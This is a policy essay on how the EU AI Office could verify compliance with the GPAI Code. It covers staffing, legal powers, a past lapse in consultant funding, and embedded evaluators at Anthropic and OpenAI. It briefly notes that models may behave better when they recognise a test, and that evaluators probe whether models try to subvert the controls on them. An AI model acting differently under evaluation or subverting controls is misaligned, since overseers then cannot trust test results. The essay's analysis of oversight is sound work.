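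The regulator could test whether the clause is verifiable by giving two inspectors the same developer's logs and seeing if they reach the same conclusion about compliance. The inspectors will have to question the engineer on duty if the logs have a gap, and repeat a test on the model if they doubt the logs. They therefore need access to records, staff and models. It is better to have this access at several developers, because a clause may be easy to check only where a company keeps good records.

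METR used similar evidence when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025. The company shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

Testing the finished model can't replace this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to work inside AI companies, so it benefits if regulators accept this argument. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, which tests of the finished model would not cover.

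### Who was there to judge the GPAI Code?

The Commission lacked much of this expertise when it found the GPAI Code adequate in August 2025. The AI Office's safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until an appointment reported in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

The office also had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the post had closed in December 2024. The Commission preferred a European candidate, according to Euronews (2025). In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief economist for competition, and she withdrew after a political backlash. It is understandable that the Commission wanted to avoid another row, but its preference ruled out many of the people who best understand the most capable models.

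The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, had taken the post. It also said that the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities, had recently held its first meeting, about a year after the Commission's opinion on the code.

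The AI Office had some capable people in 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and that its safety unit hired researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute. The experts who wrote the code also knew the subject well, but they could hardly judge their own text.

These vacancies may help explain why the Commission's reported reasons were more about the code's structure and clarity than its effect on risk, but they don't prove that the finding was wrong.

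### How many people does the AI Office have now?

Counts of the safety staff differ. Stan puts the number at 36 in July 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had told Parliament some weeks earlier that the unit employed more than 40 of the office's 140 staff, mostly people with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports a combined 71 people in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

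The AI Office's total of 140 staff is a poor guide to its capacity for judging codes because the office also has units for robotics, innovation policy, health and "AI for societal good", according to the European Commission. An opinion piece in the European Business Review made the same objection and noted that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to the team enforcing the Digital Services Act.

The chairs of the code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers, so 36 people would be two to seven per developer. Those 36 also have to handle incidents and read the answers to the AI Office's information requests. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for AI safety, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

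Judging a code takes fewer people than supervising every company, because officials can study how a clause works at three or four developers. But the same experts do both jobs, and an urgent incident will usually take priority over a review of the code.

The Commission told Euronews (2024) that the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 included no additional financing for the AI Office. It planned to transfer 20 people from other departments and recruit 80 from elsewhere.

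Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the developers' cooperation, has a simpler job than the AI Office. It does not enforce a statute or approve codes, so it can concentrate on research and testing, but it cannot fine a developer that refuses access. The AI Office has strong legal powers but is still building the team to use them.

Other public bodies can help a regulator. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, and ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Such help depends on the company's willingness to give access unless the AI Office uses its legal powers.

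### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the AI Act has allowed the AI Office to demand technical documentation, reports and other information about models from their developers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel issues a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that withholds information or refuses access can be fined.

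Before it demands access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Office could use this to question the people who ran the tests, which reading documents can't replace.

Under Article 93, the office can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, take the model off the market. If a developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. It could use this to get a safeguard that the code lacks, but only from the developer that offered it.

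These powers are meant for judging companies, so an official can't evaluate a model just because a clause of the code looks weak. The results of an evaluation can still show that a clause is weak, however.

None of these powers applied when the Commission assessed the code in 2025. It could only ask developers for evidence, and most of those developers were also deciding whether to sign the code.

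A regulator's power to appoint experts is of little use if too few are qualified. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess the most capable models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

### When the Commission's consultants ran out of money

The Commission has relied for years on outside experts, called HAS consultants, to assess harmonised standards. The consulting firm EY recruits and manages them under a contract with the Commission.

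*HAS assessment update* (Ascensão and Pargana, 2022) explains to standards writers what happened when money for assessing draft standards ran short. EY's contract ran from April 2018 to March 2022, but new sectors such as fertilisers and explosives used more of the budget than planned. In March 2021 consultants stopped meeting the committees whose drafts they assessed. In October the Commission began prioritising nearly finished drafts. From 4 February 2022 nobody could request an assessment, and 76 earlier requests remained unanswered, 32 of them for machinery.

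For almost six months, no consultant could take on a new draft. Ascensão and Pargana expected a new contract by mid-May, but the Commission signed it on 1 August, again with EY and a budget 55 percent larger, according to EUROGIP's *Harmonised standards* (2022). The budget in the tender was €10.8 million.

In the meantime, the Commission asked the committees to assess their own drafts against its checklist. Its officials "might" also assess the drafts, but nothing guaranteed an independent judgment.

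The effects continued after the gap ended. In CEN-CENELEC's *The functioning of the HAS system* (2023), a record of questions and answers from a May 2023 webinar, a participant complained that the committee for household appliances was publishing more than 80 projects without a link to EU law, after waiting months for assessments that didn't come. Only the cited editions gave a presumption of conformity, so the delay gave companies a reason to keep using older safety rules.

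Webinar participants also discussed the average compliance rate, which was only 19 percent. The figure could mean that most drafts were bad or that the consultants were too strict. One participant said that editorial comments alone had led to negative assessments. The organisers responded with a new checklist and more training for the drafters.

Other complaints concerned the consultants' consistency. The last assessment of one committee's draft raised objections that no earlier assessment had mentioned. The organisers admitted that, because of the workload, different consultants had sometimes assessed successive versions of a draft. EY also withheld the consultants' names on data protection grounds, so committees didn't know who had judged their work, and it was difficult for outsiders to notice a conflict of interest.

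The rule on independence was stricter. When a participant suggested that consultants join some drafting sessions, the organisers replied, "You cannot be an independent assessor if you have co-drafted a standard." The new contract did let consultants spend up to 25 percent of their time on communication, up from 20 percent. The AI Office would have trouble meeting the same test of independence for the GPAI Code.

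A regulator can reasonably hire experts for knowledge it needs only occasionally. But it needs enough in-house expertise to keep working when a contract lapses and to recognise when a consultant is wrong. If the AI Office had to assess a revised GPAI Code during a gap like the one in 2022, it might have to rely on the drafters' account of their own work.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September.

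Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

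A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of them have described their terms in some detail, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
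| Access | Employee-like | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records |
| What the evaluator may disclose about its limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | The conditions and limitations of its work | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any further access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

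NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge but considers the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable. Both points seem right, because six weeks is long enough to find out whether OpenAI's tests for deception are any good but too short to learn how the whole company manages risk.

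The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for the GPAI Code, because one of the most disputed questions about the AI Act is whether it applies to models before release. If Transluce finds a serious problem in a model that OpenAI has not released, it can't tell the public.

### What METR's access revealed

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access can change a conclusion. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR, which had read the private version of the Risk Report, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

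*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

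The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. An official who had read only the public version would have learned which side of the threshold Anthropic chose, but not how close the choice was. Under the GPAI Code, developers use such thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The public still can't check METR's reasoning. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and the report lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

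METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A regulator would therefore need experts who could interpret the evidence for themselves. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

### Could a regulator rely on these evaluators?

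Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

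The objection about authority is correct. Bank supervisors have a legal right to be in the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. METR can at least afford more staff, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, several times the HAS tender. The social ties are harder to assess. They matter little when METR reports a number that others can check, but more when it must decide whether a risk is "low".

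A regulator can use such findings if it treats them as evidence and checks the reasoning, as the court in *Susquehanna* expected the SEC to do with a clearing house's analysis. The AI Office would repeat the SEC's mistake if it adopted a redacted report's conclusion without seeing the evidence the evaluator saw.

The AI Office can probably avoid this by demanding the missing evidence from the developer under Article 91. Transluce, for example, will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms don't give any regulator a copy, but the AI Office could ask OpenAI for one.

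The evaluators also ask different questions from the AI Office. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and does not have to establish whether OpenAI followed the GPAI Code. The AI Office would learn more if evaluators recorded which clause of the code applied to each failure and whether the company had followed it.

Wider access increases the risk of theft, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one of them, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they got no sensitive information. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what outsiders take away, and the AI Office needs good security before it asks for more access.

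### Can documents, lawsuits and whistleblowers do the job?

In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties for AI developers rest on the developers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify their claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

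A sceptic could reply that the EU doesn't need to repeat the companies' work. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns and rely on penalties to deter false ones. The AI Office could likewise read developers' documents, fine developers that mislead it, and leave courts to compensate people for harm. Employees can already report violations through its whistleblower tool, and companies that build on another company's model can report them through a separate channel.

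This is an inexpensive way to catch dishonesty, and the AI Office should use it, but it works less well for honest mistakes. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the developer's report may be honest but wrong, and no employee will know there is anything to report. Lawsuits come after the harm, and compensation would be little help after a biological attack. A judge also needs experts to decide which safeguards were necessary.

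Whistleblowers are even less likely to reveal that a code is too weak. An employee can report that a developer skipped a test the code requires, but if the code doesn't require the test, the developer may not have violated anything and the employee has no obvious reason to contact the AI Office.

The office can usually rely on documents to check compliance with deadlines for incident reports and with many security measures. It could save its evaluators for the clauses that let developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and have them repeat a sample of those tests at a few companies. If two developers had reported the same level of risk but the repeated tests showed very different levels, the Commission would know which clause to tighten.
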